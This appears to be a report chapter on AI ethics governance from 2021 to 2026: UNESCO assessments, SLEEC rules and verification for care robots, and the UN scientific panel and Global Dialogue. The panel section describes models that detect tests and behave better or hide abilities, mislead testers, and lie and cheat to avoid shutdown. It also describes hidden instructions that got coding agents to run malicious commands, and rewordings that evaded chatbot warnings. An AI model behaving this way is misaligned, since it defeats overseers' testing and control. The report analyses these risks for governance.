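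Chile offers the clearest link between an assessment and later legislation. UNESCO's *Chile* (2023) was among the earliest country reports. In May 2024 the Chilean government updated its national AI policy and sent Congress a bill to regulate AI, and UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. The order of events supports this. But the bill sorts AI systems by risk and bans the most dangerous uses, much like the EU's AI Act, so Chile might have introduced a similar bill without UNESCO.

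A change in procurement would be easier to trace. If a ministry added questions from the Ethical Impact Assessment to its tenders, anyone could compare tenders from before and after and see whether a bidder with poor answers ever lost a contract.

India's report appeared in February 2026, the month New Delhi hosted an international summit on AI. The table lists some of the methodology's questions alongside Indian law and policy as of that month.

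| Question, shortened | India in February 2026 | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the data-protection law let people delete their data? | A 2023 Act creates the right, but it takes effect only in May 2027 | Whether a model trained on the data still reproduces it |
| Does that law provide for enforcement and compensation? | Fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees, but no compensation for the people harmed | Whether a fine changes the company's software |
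| Is there a freedom-of-information act? | Yes, since 2005 | Whether officials understand the program they bought well enough to explain it |
| Is there binding AI regulation or soft law? | Voluntary guidelines, published in November 2025 | Whether companies follow them |
| Is there data to train AI in all official languages? | A public programme works on 22 languages | How many mistakes the software makes in each |

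The first row shows why a plain yes can mislead. The law includes the right to deletion, but an Indian who asked a company to delete her data in February 2026 could not yet rely on it. The questionnaire is most useful in the second row, where it reveals a gap that readers might miss because the maximum fine is large.

Moving from assessing a country to assessing a system makes the most difference in the last row. A speech program for farmers might misunderstand 8% of words in Hindi and 30% in Santali, a language with about seven million speakers in India (the error rates are invented). India could answer yes to the question about training data in both cases. An official who wanted the program to serve Santali speakers properly would have to set a maximum error rate for each language and accept that meeting those limits might delay the launch.

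### The Riyadh forum and the American withdrawal

UNESCO's fourth global forum on AI ethics opened in Riyadh on 15 September 2026. It drew about 1,200 participants to more than 30 sessions, according to Xinhua's Arabic service. Almost five years after states adopted the principles, the main subject was still how to put them into practice. Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, said that "governance struggles to keep pace" with AI (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026).

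Ministers and other representatives adopted a joint declaration at a closed session. According to allAfrica's *Une déclaration internationale appelle à un déploiement 'éthique, sûr et durable'* (2026), the declaration calls for more international cooperation, more help from UNESCO with national strategies, and particular attention to the needs of developing countries, especially in Africa. None of these points is a requirement that an AI system could be tested against.

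Abdullah Alghamdi, who heads the Saudi data and AI authority, told the forum that countries should share common principles but adapt their policies to their own priorities and cultures. Saudi Arabia issued AI ethics principles in 2022 and added a national framework for managing AI risks and a set of AI ethics labels in 2026. Adaptation makes sense for requirements such as which languages a chatbot must support, but it is more worrying for the ban on mass surveillance, because a government can define the term to exclude its own surveillance.

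The United States took no part in the 2021 decision because it had left UNESCO at the end of 2018. It rejoined in July 2023, but two years later the Trump administration announced that it would leave again, citing UNESCO's admission of Palestine as a member and its support for social and cultural causes that the administration considered divisive. The United States remains a member until the withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026.

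The Recommendation contains no binding rules, so the US withdrawal from UNESCO will not free American companies from any. But UNESCO will lose the US contribution, which was about 8% of its budget, and how thoroughly it can assess a country depends partly on its funds. The government with the most influence over leading AI companies will also no longer have to report to UNESCO on what it has done.

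### Does self-reporting change anything?

Critics argue that a system of voluntary reports without penalties changes little. A government can choose what to emphasise, its officials sit on the team that guides the assessment, and nothing happens if it ignores the resulting plan. China joined in adopting the Recommendation although its police already used facial recognition on a very large scale, and the passage on mass surveillance did not oblige it to remove any cameras. In the critics' view, 193 states could agree so readily because the Recommendation required so little of them.

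UNESCO argues that many governments lack the staff and laws to regulate AI, and that a penalty from UNESCO would not supply either. Gabriela Ramos, then its assistant director-general, wrote in the foreword to the country methodology that industry self-regulation is "insufficient" and that the world needs "capable governments". The assessments are meant to help build such governments. UNESCO also points to the independent researcher, the published report and the option of repeating the assessment later, which would let citizens see whether their government had followed the plan's recommendations.

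This is a good answer for a country that wants to regulate AI but does not know where to begin, since a ministry with three officials working on AI may get more from a list of missing laws than from a threat. It is a poor answer for a government that can protect people but prefers not to. Repeat assessments could show how many countries are in each position if they record whether the gaps in the earlier report have closed, and not only whether the country has published another strategy.

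### The UN's own systems and AI in health

UN organisations also use AI, for example to translate documents or plan the delivery of aid. In September 2022 the board of their chief executives endorsed ten principles for this use, drawing on UNESCO's text. The principles require that, as a rule, humans make life and death decisions and other decisions that affect people's fundamental rights. The second category is broader than anything in UNESCO's passage on life and death, and could cover a decision to stop a refugee family's food aid.

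The board's members can order their own staff to comply, which UNESCO cannot do with governments. This matters because UN organisations generally have immunity from national courts, so a family that loses its aid may be unable to challenge the decision in court. It is harder to establish whether a human really decides. In a hypothetical office where 20 officials each work 35 hours a week and together must confirm 10,000 decisions a week, they have about four minutes for each decision. That may be enough to catch a misspelt name, but not to find out why a program classed a widow with four children as no longer needing food.

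The World Health Organization (WHO) published its guidance on AI for health in June 2021, five months before UNESCO's Recommendation. WHO's six principles, which are no more testable than most of UNESCO's, are to protect autonomy; to promote well-being, safety and the public interest; to ensure transparency; to foster responsibility; to ensure inclusiveness and equity; and to promote AI that is responsive and sustainable.

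In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large models that work with text, images and other data. It recommends that governments require independent auditors to examine such models after release, when providers deploy them on a large scale, and to publish the results broken down by characteristics such as age, race and disability. Suppose 3,000 men and 1,000 women who are having heart attacks use a symptom checker, and it misses the heart attacks of 90 men and 70 women. It misses 4% overall, but 3% for men and 7% for women. The breakdown WHO recommends would reveal that difference, and a health ministry would then have to decide how large a difference to accept.

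## Deriving checkable rules for care robots and other agents, 2022 to 2026

UNESCO left it to others to write tests for its principles. Since 2022, a group of researchers centred on the universities of York and Toronto has developed a method for turning such principles into SLEEC rules, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they come from. Software can check the rules for faults, and a robot can be tested against them. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, paid for part of the work.

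In 2026 Calinescu and colleagues divided the method into five stages. Developers list the system's capabilities, write rules with the people affected, check the rules for faults, build them into the system, and verify that the system obeys them. If problems arise at one stage, the team may return to an earlier one or end the project. The paper's running example is a prototype care robot from the ALMI project. It helps someone with mild physical and cognitive impairments cook pasta and can call for help after a fall or fire.

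### From capabilities to rules

A robot's capabilities can create ethical problems or help to solve them. A camera threatens privacy, for example, but a robot that can see that its user is unwell needs a way to call someone. The ALMI team chose its robot's tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. Later work on ethical requirements added capabilities, such as checking whether the user is busy before announcing a meal.

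In the second stage, a group that might include ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and users selects the principles that matter for this robot and looks for a concrete proxy for each. The proxy for autonomy is the user's assent to a call for help, which the robot obtains through voice recognition. The robot records only whether the user agreed to the call, although a woman who has fallen may want it to ring her daughter instead of the emergency service, or to bring her a chair so that she can pull herself up.

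The group then writes rules in a simple language that lawyers and ethicists can read:

when *event* and *condition* then *response* within *time* unless *other condition* then *other response*

The first condition, the time limit and the "unless" part are optional. The "unless" part, called a defeater, switches off or replaces the ordinary response. Calinescu and colleagues give three rules for the ALMI robot, shown here in plain English.

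| Rule | When | Then | Unless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meal | It is mealtime | Inform the user within 10 minutes | The user is occupied; then remind the user later |
| Smoke | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | No exception |
| Fall | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | The person does not assent; then do not call for 4 minutes |

The smoke rule needs only stated operating conditions to become a testable requirement. The meal rule is weaker because "later" has no limit. A robot could put off the lunch reminder all afternoon while a user with a poor memory watches television. A limit of two postponements of 15 minutes each would fix this, though users who prefer a late lunch might object.

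### A refusal and a smoke alarm

The third stage checks for faults that are easy to miss when reading rules one at a time. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help. The fall rule forbids the robot to call until minute 4 has passed. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *s*, the smoke rule requires the robot to call by minute *s* + 2. The robot can obey both rules only if *s* + 2 is greater than 4, so the rules conflict when the alarm sounds at minute 2 or earlier.

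| Alarm sounds | Call due by | Time left for the call, 4-minute ban | Time left for the call, 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 0 | Minute 2 | None | Minutes 1 to 2 |
| Minute 1 | Minute 3 | None | Minutes 1 to 3 |
| Minute 2 | Minute 4 | None | Minutes 2 to 4 |
| Minute 3 | Minute 5 | Minutes 4 to 5 | Minutes 3 to 5 |

These figures use the four-minute ban in the published table of rules. The paper's text mentions a three-minute ban, which would cause the conflict only for alarms up to one minute after the fall.

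Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, which always leaves time for a call if the alarm follows the fall. The two requirements can still conflict if the alarm comes first. If it sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot has not yet called, the call is due 30 seconds after the fall, but the ban lasts 60 seconds. A robot that always calls within a minute of the alarm would avoid this conflict.

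The shorter ban protects the user's refusal for only a minute. After that the rule neither requires nor forbids a call, so a robot complies whether it summons an ambulance after 61 seconds or never calls. The change also weakens refusals when there is no fire. If users refuse help 500 times a year and a smoke alarm follows in one of those cases (invented figures), the other 499 refusals lose protection too. It may be better to let the smoke alarm override the refusal and keep the four-minute ban in all other cases. The paper's own account of the implementation gives the smoke alarm priority in this way.

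Rules can also be bad without conflicting. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), by Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, gives an assistive robot five minutes instead of two to call after a smoke alarm. The longer limit removes the conflict with a four-minute ban on calling, because the robot can always call in the fifth minute, but the user could be lying in a burning kitchen until then.

### The person who cannot answer

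A second fault in the fall rule is more serious because it affects the people who most need help. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the robot treats her silence as a refusal and is not allowed to call.

Calinescu and colleagues correct this with an added condition. The ban now applies only if the person does not assent and is responsive.

| Person on the floor | Original rule | Revised rule |
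|---|---|---|
| Agrees to a call | Call within 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |
| Answers, but does not agree | No call for 4 minutes | No call for 1 minute |
| Does not respond | No call for 4 minutes | Call within 4 minutes |

The robot now needs a new capability, which could be asking "Are you okay?" and using a trained perception system to detect a reply. If a deaf user doesn't hear the question, the result is an unnecessary visit, which is fairly harmless. But the robot might also mistake a voice on the radio for a reply and leave an unconscious woman on the floor.

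Concussion is harder to deal with because someone who has hit her head may clearly say she is fine when she isn't, and the robot's users already have cognitive impairments. The revised rule treats her answer like anyone else's. A doctor might want the robot to call for help after any blow to the head, but then a user who bumps her head lightly and knows what she wants could not refuse the call.

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a formal logic that evaluates a rule's conditions at the moment the triggering event occurs. Suppose a man falls, refuses help and loses consciousness 30 seconds later. The revised rule would still ban a call for the rest of the minute and never require one afterwards, because he was responsive when he fell. The group would need another rule, perhaps one requiring the robot to call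 within a minute whenever a person on the floor stops responding.

### Nine case studies and 233 rules

The ALMI checks use two kinds of software. One compares rules in pairs, and the other, by Feng and colleagues, translates a whole set of rules into logic and uses a solver to check whether any sequence of events satisfies them all.

The group checks whether rules are too strict by describing something the robot ought to be able to do, such as staying with a user for 30 minutes after a fall. The solver then searches for a sequence in which the robot does this without breaking a rule. In one of the paper's examples, the robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It must leave by minute 25, so no sequence allows it to stay for 30 minutes.

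To test whether the rules are too weak, the group describes a harm, and the solver searches for a sequence of events in which the harm occurs even though the robot obeys every rule. If the solver finds one, the rules are insufficient. The software also checks for redundant rules. For example, if the robot must signal at once when someone asks it to open the curtains, and open them within 20 minutes of the signal, a separate 30-minute limit adds nothing.

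Feng and colleagues tried this on nine systems, including the ALMI robot, a drone that treats tree diseases, a hospital triage system and a monitor of drivers' attention. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist, helped to write the 233 rules and reviewed them by hand. The software then took less than a minute per system to find these faults:

| Fault | Number |
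|---|---|
| Conflict in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundant rule | 8 |
| Rules too strict for the system's purpose | 2 |
| Rules too weak to prevent a harm | 38 |

(These add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62, and Kolyakov and colleagues later gave 40 for the same number of rules.)

Each conflict involved only two or three rules and arose in very particular circumstances, so a human reader could easily miss it. The driver monitor had eight of the 20 conflicts and both cases of excessive strictness, which would have kept it from achieving two of its main purposes. The participants said the software would have saved them at least ten hours of manual review.

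These results are good evidence that the checks find real faults in carefully written rules. They are weaker evidence about how the method would work elsewhere, because the people who wrote the rules also co-authored the paper, though Feng and colleagues kept them separate from the software's developers. The software also does not look for one class of conflict, so rules that pass the checks may still contradict each other.

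The 38 insufficiencies required the most judgement. The software had reported 44, and the participants dismissed six after discussion. One question was whether it is harmful to let patients disconnect their health sensors. A cardiologist and a patient tired of wearing them might well disagree, and the solver depends on the answer they agree on.

### Enforcing rules while a robot is running

In the fourth stage, developers build the rules into the robot. Calinescu and colleagues recommend labelling training data to show which examples follow the rules and which break them. They also recommend adding guardrails, which are separate programs that check the robot's decisions and block those that break a rule. Developers can update a guardrail without retraining the whole robot.

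De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built such a program for a humanoid robot that assists patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules. For example, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why she cannot eat yet. If her blood sugar is low, it instead gives her an approved snack and tells the nurse. The program identifies the situation, determines which rules apply and sends the required action to the robot, overriding its other plans.

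The team generated 750 random situations, and the program chose the expected action in all of them. The program added an average delay of 76 milliseconds, which no patient would notice. In separate tests with much larger sets of rules, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the set's size, but current sets are far too small for this to matter.

The perfect result shows only that the program applies the rules correctly. The tests gave it simulated conditions in place of the robot's own perception, so they do not show that the robot can recognise low blood sugar. The expected actions also came from the rules themselves, so a program that follows a bad rule would still pass.

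The rule for exercise sessions shows how this can happen. When a patient stops exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The rule has three exceptions, in this order: the patient did too few repetitions, so the robot encourages her; it has already encouraged her, so it asks what she wants; the exercise has caused a physical problem, so it suspends the session and alerts the nurse. De Sanctis and colleagues adopt the logic of *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023), in which each exception counts only if all the earlier ones also hold. In the language that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the last exception that holds apparently decides by itself. The same words then lead to different actions:

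| Patient who has hurt her knee | Exceptions depend on earlier ones | Last exception that holds decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finished all her repetitions | Show the next exercise | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| Did too few, not yet encouraged | Encourage her to continue | Suspend and alert the nurse |
| Did too few, already encouraged | Suspend and alert the nurse | Suspend and alert the nurse |

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the order deliberately, so that the robot does not mistake a lack of motivation for an injury. They add that the robot's main program, not the ethical rules, should handle severe physical problems. That division may be reasonable, but a nurse reading the rule would probably expect an injury to stop the session in every case. She would learn otherwise only if someone showed her the table or a patient got hurt.

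The researchers interviewed four academics who had published on SLEEC methods, but no nurses or patients validated the rules. The team also demonstrated the exercise rule on a real robot, but that prototype does not yet implement time limits. It therefore could not enforce the rule that if a patient sleeps through a meal, the robot has five minutes to wake him gently before it alerts the nurse.

### What a proof covers

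The fifth stage is verification. The developers draw a model of the robot's behaviour, and a program called a model checker examines every sequence of events that the model allows. If a sequence breaks a rule, the program prints it.

In the ALMI example, the engineers have let the robot finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The checker finds this sequence:

| Minutes after the fall | Event |
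|---|---|
| 0 | The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients |
| 3 | The robot abandons the ingredients |
| 5 | The user assents and the robot calls for support |

The robot calls a minute too late. It calls two minutes after it abandons its task with the ingredients, so to call on time it has to abandon that task within two minutes of the fall. The engineers would have to change the design and run the check again.

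This result is stronger than a set of trials can give, because a model checker covers every sequence in the model, including ones that nobody would think to stage. The 299 trials of the care robot's camera supported a success rate of 99%, and the drone benchmark REBAR samples simulated flights. But the proof applies only to the model and depends on several assumptions.

| What the checker can prove | What it has to assume |
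|---|---|
| The call always follows the event "person on the floor" in time | Every real fall produces that event |
| The robot never calls during the ban after a refusal | The robot understood the user's answer |
| The modelled behaviour obeys the rules | The software behaves like the model, and the rules are right |

If the fall detector missed 5% of falls (an invented figure), the robot would do nothing for the person on the floor in ten of every 200 falls. It would break no rule, because the rule applies only when the detector registers a fall. Staged falls would expose the problem, so a manufacturer needs trials of the sensors as well as a proof about the rules.

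Existing tools can generate the robot's code from the model, which reduces the risk that the two differ. They cannot determine how long a user's consent remains valid. A user who agreed on Monday that the robot may call for help might change her mind by Thursday, but asking her every hour would be intolerable. Calinescu and colleagues list this mismatch between the timescale of human consent and the robot's split-second cycles as an unsolved problem.

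### When a patient withdraws consent

A list of rules doesn't show which value each rule serves, so people may sacrifice a value without noticing. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues (2026) instead start by turning each value into a goal with a stated source, principle and proxy, alongside the system's ordinary goals. Software then translates the goals into SLEEC rules and checks them.

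They tried this on a network of body sensors that watches for medical emergencies. A patient may reduce her consent from full to partial monitoring, and the system must then stop tracking her outdoors. But another rule requires outdoor tracking to be under way within 300 seconds of its start. If she reduces her consent during that time, the system cannot obey both rules.

Two requirements experts and the system's engineer discussed what to do. The engineer objected that switching off the sensors would undermine the system's main function. They agreed that the system should anonymise the data and transmit them differently, and they removed the rule against outdoor tracking. The software had exposed the conflict, and the goals showed that autonomy was at stake. Yet the sensors still measure the patient after she has asked the system to stop. No patient took part in the discussion. A patient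 might have accepted the compromise, or asked why the engineers could not build sensors with an off-switch.

### Testing generative AI for harm

Unlike the care robot, a chatbot or image generator has no short list of actions, and outsiders usually cannot inspect its workings. In *Ethics Testing*, Tan, Wang and Li (2026) therefore treat it as a black box and look only at requests and responses. They refer to UNESCO's principle of doing no harm, which they think software testers have neglected in favour of fairness.

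Tan and colleagues' tester starts with a harmless request, adds harmful content by a fixed method, and checks whether the system gives a warning. Judging the result is harder than measuring whether a car stopped in time, because no instrument measures whether a picture is harmful. They partly avoid this problem by comparing how the system responds to requests that mean much the same. If it warns the user about one wording, it should also warn about the other.

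Five small case studies of older tools, including ChatGPT 3.5, revealed several failures. Changing the sentence structure, or the phrase that assigned the chatbot a role, was enough to avoid a warning. Harmful words drew no comment when used as names in a computer program. One design tool rejected a video request but produced an image from a similar one. The studies included only one or two requests of each kind, so they cannot show how often such failures occurred, and newer systems may behave differently.

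A larger test could produce a proper requirement. A tester might write 500 pairs of harmful requests and require the system to treat both requests in a pair alike in at least 490 cases (both figures are hypothetical). A system that refused or fulfilled every request would pass, so the requirement would also need a minimum refusal rate for harmful requests and a maximum for harmless ones. Someone would then have to decide which requests are harmful. Tan and colleagues expect a warning whenever a user puts a violent phrase into a program, but a programmer working on a murder-mystery game might reasonably find that absurd.

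### No list of rules is complete

Alan Turing argued in 1950 that nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. The case studies support his argument: more than half of the faults that Feng and colleagues found were insufficiencies, and the most common remedy was to add a rule. Worse, the software can check only for harms that someone has described. If nobody in the group thinks of a user who faints after refusing help, the checks won't show that the rules omit this case.

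Calinescu and colleagues quote Turing and accept that it is difficult to know when a set of rules is sufficient. They propose more systematic ways of finding exceptions, shared collections of rules for similar systems, and formal criteria for when to stop. None of these would make a set of rules complete, but shared collections could help a lot, because a second manufacturer of care robots would not have to rediscover cases such as the unconscious user.

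De Sanctis and colleagues define ethical behaviour on the assumption that their set of rules is complete, and admit that an incomplete set could let the robot behave unacceptably. This problem is less serious because, as they also point out, the rules only constrain the robot, and its ordinary program still decides everything else. A care robot with 39 good rules and some gaps is safer than the same robot without the rules, provided that nobody presents them as proof that it is ethical. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* also concludes that an ethical review of the entire system "remains essential".

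Conditions that come in degrees are a further problem. A rule may forbid opening the curtains while the user is undressed, but a man in a vest is neither clearly dressed nor clearly undressed. Assadi and Inverardi (2026) propose using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*. The robot might treat the man as 40% undressed (an invented figure). Someone then has to decide at what percentage the curtains stay closed, and the user may disagree with that decision.

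### When the stakeholders disagree

People can accept a rule's wording and still disagree about its purpose. One of the rehabilitation robot's rules forbids it to share a patient's data without her consent. Two of the four experts thought this protected her autonomy, while another thought it merely reflected the law. De Sanctis and colleagues adopted the second view. The robot behaves the same either way, but if the law changed, a team that saw the rule as purely legal might delete it.

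Calinescu and colleagues want better methods of deliberation, so that the people affected by a particular system could agree on how to rank its values. If those people cannot agree, Calinescu and colleagues think the developers should cancel the project. They consider this a good outcome because it keeps a system that might violate people's norms out of use. This argument is persuasive for a new kind of police robot but less so for a care robot, because cancelling the project can also harm people. For example, an old man who would have accepted the robot's imperfect rules may fall at home and have to wait for a neighbour to find him.

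The choice of participants affects the result as much as the method of discussion. The engineer of the body sensors could explain why switching them off was unacceptable, but nobody present could describe what it is like to wear them. A rule could bar projects from removing a protection for patients unless patients have taken part in the discussion, and compliance would be easy to check from the minutes.

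### Agents without a model to check

A more technical objection concerns AI agents built on language models. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) contrasts them with older software agents, which followed explicit rules that let a designer prove certain bad states would never occur. Language-model agents follow norms that are largely implicit in their training and in plain-language instructions. Engineers can model how the ALMI robot moves from cooking to calling for help, but they have no comparable model of everything a chatbot might write.

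*Think Before You Act* (2026) argues that such agents don't need rules in formal logic, because a language model can read a company's policy as it stands, apply it to the case at hand and record its reasoning for an auditor. This avoids losing meaning when the policy is translated into logic, and the agent can handle unforeseen cases. But sensible reasoning in 500 recorded cases does not prove that the agent will reason sensibly in the next one, and the agent may give a good explanation for a bad decision.

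*Reading the Room* (2026) gives another reason for caution. In its experiments, language-model agents had to work out a community's hidden norm to gain access to other agents' reasoning. They also copied unnecessary behaviour, even when it carried an explicit penalty, and agents that were better at following norms copied more of it. A care robot that learned manners this way might pick up nurses' bad habits, such as talking over the patient's head, along with good ones such as knocking.

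The SLEEC researchers put the checkable part outside the agent. De Sanctis and colleagues note that their program can supervise a system that learns, because it needs only information about the situation and the available actions. For example, a language model could plan the care robot's day while a small, verified program determines whether the robot may call the emergency service.

Guardrails work best when the harm lies in a distinct action. A guardrail can stop a shopping agent from paying more than 200 dollars, since a payment is a single event that the software can intercept. It is much less able to catch an AI companion that gradually flatters a lonely user into dependence over 3,000 messages, because each message is harmless by itself.

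## The General Assembly's panel and dialogue, and new national commitments, 2024 to 2026

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI in March 2024, more than two years after UNESCO's Recommendation. It has since created a scientific panel and an annual conference on AI, but neither can set requirements. In autumn 2026, the United States reached a voluntary accord with six companies, and Britain proposed an international agreement on human control.

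### Two resolutions and a compact

The United States proposed the March 2024 resolution, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. One paragraph, which comes close to a behavioural rule, calls on states to stop using AI systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law, or that pose undue risks to human rights. If an AI system that decides benefit claims wrongly refused far more applicants born abroad than applicants born in the country, a minister could keep it running by arguing that engineers will eventually fix it, so lawful operation is not impossible.

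China proposed a second resolution, which the Assembly adopted that July. It asks governments to help developing countries build their AI skills and infrastructure.

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, as an annex to the broader Pact for the Future. States committed to familiar ethical principles: identifying and reducing the risks of new technology and ensuring human oversight of it. More practically, they also decided to create the panel and the conference, though they needed another 11 months to agree on the terms of both.

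### What the panel and the dialogue may do

The Assembly settled those terms in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025, again without a vote. The table is based on the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

| | Scientific panel | Global Dialogue on AI Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity for three years | Governments, companies, researchers and civil society |
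| What it produces | One report a year, plus briefs on particular themes | A meeting of up to two days a year, and a summary by its two co-chairs |
| What it may do | Assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts | Discuss cooperation and compare practices, including on human oversight |
| What it may not do | Prescribe policy | Adopt rules |

Neither the panel nor the dialogue may deal with military AI. If a company sells the same vision software to warehouses and to an army, the panel may consider only its use in the warehouses.

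The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel could report, for example, that a model misled its testers in a quarter of trials, but it could not recommend that governments limit the rate to 1%. The Assembly also gave it no right to inspect a company's model, so it depends on research that others choose to publish.

The United States nevertheless objected to the panel. According to the Inquirer, an American representative said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. This complaint is strange because the panel has no authority over anyone. The United States had a better case when it criticised the lack of transparency in how the 40 members were selected from more than 2,600 candidates.

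In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had left open how it understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. Under the resolution, members must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their terms, but nobody has to publish the disclosures. A rule that the UN publish each disclosure within 30 days would be easy to check, but compliance would not show whether a member's employer had influenced the report.

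### The panel on the reliability of tests

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report represents a broad consensus, so individual members may disagree with particular points. Its central warning is that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them.

Part of the problem is that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly see the data that companies choose to share. The panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which third parties assess to common standards. The other problems would remain even if every company were honest.

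| Problem the panel describes | What it does to a pass-or-fail test |
|---|---|
| A model has memorised published answers during training | A high score does not show that the model can answer similar new questions |
| Many models score almost perfectly | The test cannot separate a very capable model from a better one |
| A model recognises that it is in a test | It may behave better than usual, or hide a dangerous ability |
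| A model misleads people about its knowledge or plans | Testers cannot rely on its own account of what it is doing |
| Several AI agents work together | Tests of each agent alone miss faults that arise between them |

A model that recognises tests can pass them without meeting the requirement, even if the tester has done everything correctly. In an invented example, a regulator sets 1,000 tasks and allows a model to break its safety instructions in at most 2% of them. The model recognises 800 of the tasks as tests and follows its instructions in all of those. It takes the other 200 for real work and breaks its instructions in ten of them. Its measured failure rate is 1%, so it passes. In use, all its tasks are real work, and it breaks its instructions in 5% of them, the same rate as in those 200 tasks.

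More trials would not help, because the model would recognise most of those as well. The 299 trials of the care robot's camera support a success rate of 99% only if the robot behaves the same way in a laboratory and in a bedroom. Testers can reasonably assume this of a camera switch, but they can no longer take it for granted with an advanced language model. The panel notes that researchers have already observed models lying and cheating to avoid being shut down.

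The panel describes several partial remedies. Testers can keep their questions private and set tasks for a model to carry out in a working environment. They can also examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but for a closed model they need deeper access than companies usually give. Governments can collect reports of incidents that occur after a model is released.

The panel also concludes that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and not just the model. In its evidence on AI coding agents, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that the agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. Testing the underlying model with ordinary questions would not reveal this weakness. A regulator could require an agent to resist at least 99% of 2,000 such attacks (invented figures),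 although attackers would soon write new ones.

### Human oversight without a measure

UNESCO, the OECD and the diplomats in the weapons talks all want people to oversee AI or be able to intervene, a principle that governments have been endorsing since 2019. But according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, nobody has yet turned oversight into "a measurable requirement" that specifies when people can intervene, whether they can reverse what an AI system has done, and who is accountable for it.

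The panel points out that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, does not automatically improve the results. Having a person approve every action is also impractical. If a company's agents take 40,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each, the reviews take 333 hours a day, which would require 42 people working eight hours each. The panel would assign people mainly to uncertain cases, ethical judgements and work that software cannot yet verify. If 200 of the 40,000 actions fall into those groups, one person can review them in an hour and 40 minutes, but the company has to show that its software picks out the right 200.

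The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, such as codes of ethics, laws and technical standards. Their effects are rarely measured. Some instruments include no way to measure them, and others record only inputs such as training programmes, much as UNESCO's country assessments record laws and skills. The panel calls the evidence of their real-world effectiveness "thin". The instruments may work, but governments have little basis for choosing among them.

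### The first Global Dialogue

The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the figures in the co-chairs' summary are lower, at more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. On either count, far more governments attended than had helped draft UNESCO's Recommendation.

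Participants called for a move from abstract ethics to implementation. Much of the practical discussion in the co-chairs' summary is about investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, particularly in developing countries. These aims are sensible, and a government needs trained staff before it can test anything, but more computing power alone would not show whether a country's welfare software treats people fairly.

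Governments also differed over whether to mention human rights.

| No reference to human rights | Explicit reference to human rights law |
|---|---|
| The Group of 77 (a large bloc of developing countries) and China | European Union |
| The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building | Australia |
| Turkey | Uruguay |
| Japan | |

EJIL: Talk! concludes from these statements that governments disagree about the need for an approach based on human rights. The evidence is suggestive, but a government may leave human rights out of a short speech without rejecting them. China, Japan and Turkey all joined in adopting UNESCO's Recommendation, whose first value is human rights and dignity. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, so it appears on both sides of the table.

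The wording matters because human rights law already has courts, complaint procedures and case law. If a program refuses a disabled woman a grant because of her disability, she may be able to challenge the refusal as discrimination. A commitment to closing the "AI divide" does not give her grounds for a challenge, although it may fund training for the official who reviews her case.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the co-chairs acknowledged that views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". It also reports that the second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. These co-chairs are to seek agreement among governments on "common understandings" of the priorities for international AI governance.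 Governments will consider these understandings at a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027, when they may also decide whether to keep the panel and the Dialogue.

### The commitments of autumn 2026

Governments and the UN secretary-general did not wait for that review before making new proposals.

| Initiative | What it adds | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| US accord with six companies, September | A procedure with deadlines | Whether each company has an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 |
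| Secretary-General's call for a framework, November | A principle, and a request for procedures | Whether states have agreed on a framework by November 2027 |
| Britain's Manchester Compact, November | A principle, with suggested procedures | Nothing, until states agree on a text |

None of the three yet includes a testable requirement for the behaviour of an AI system.

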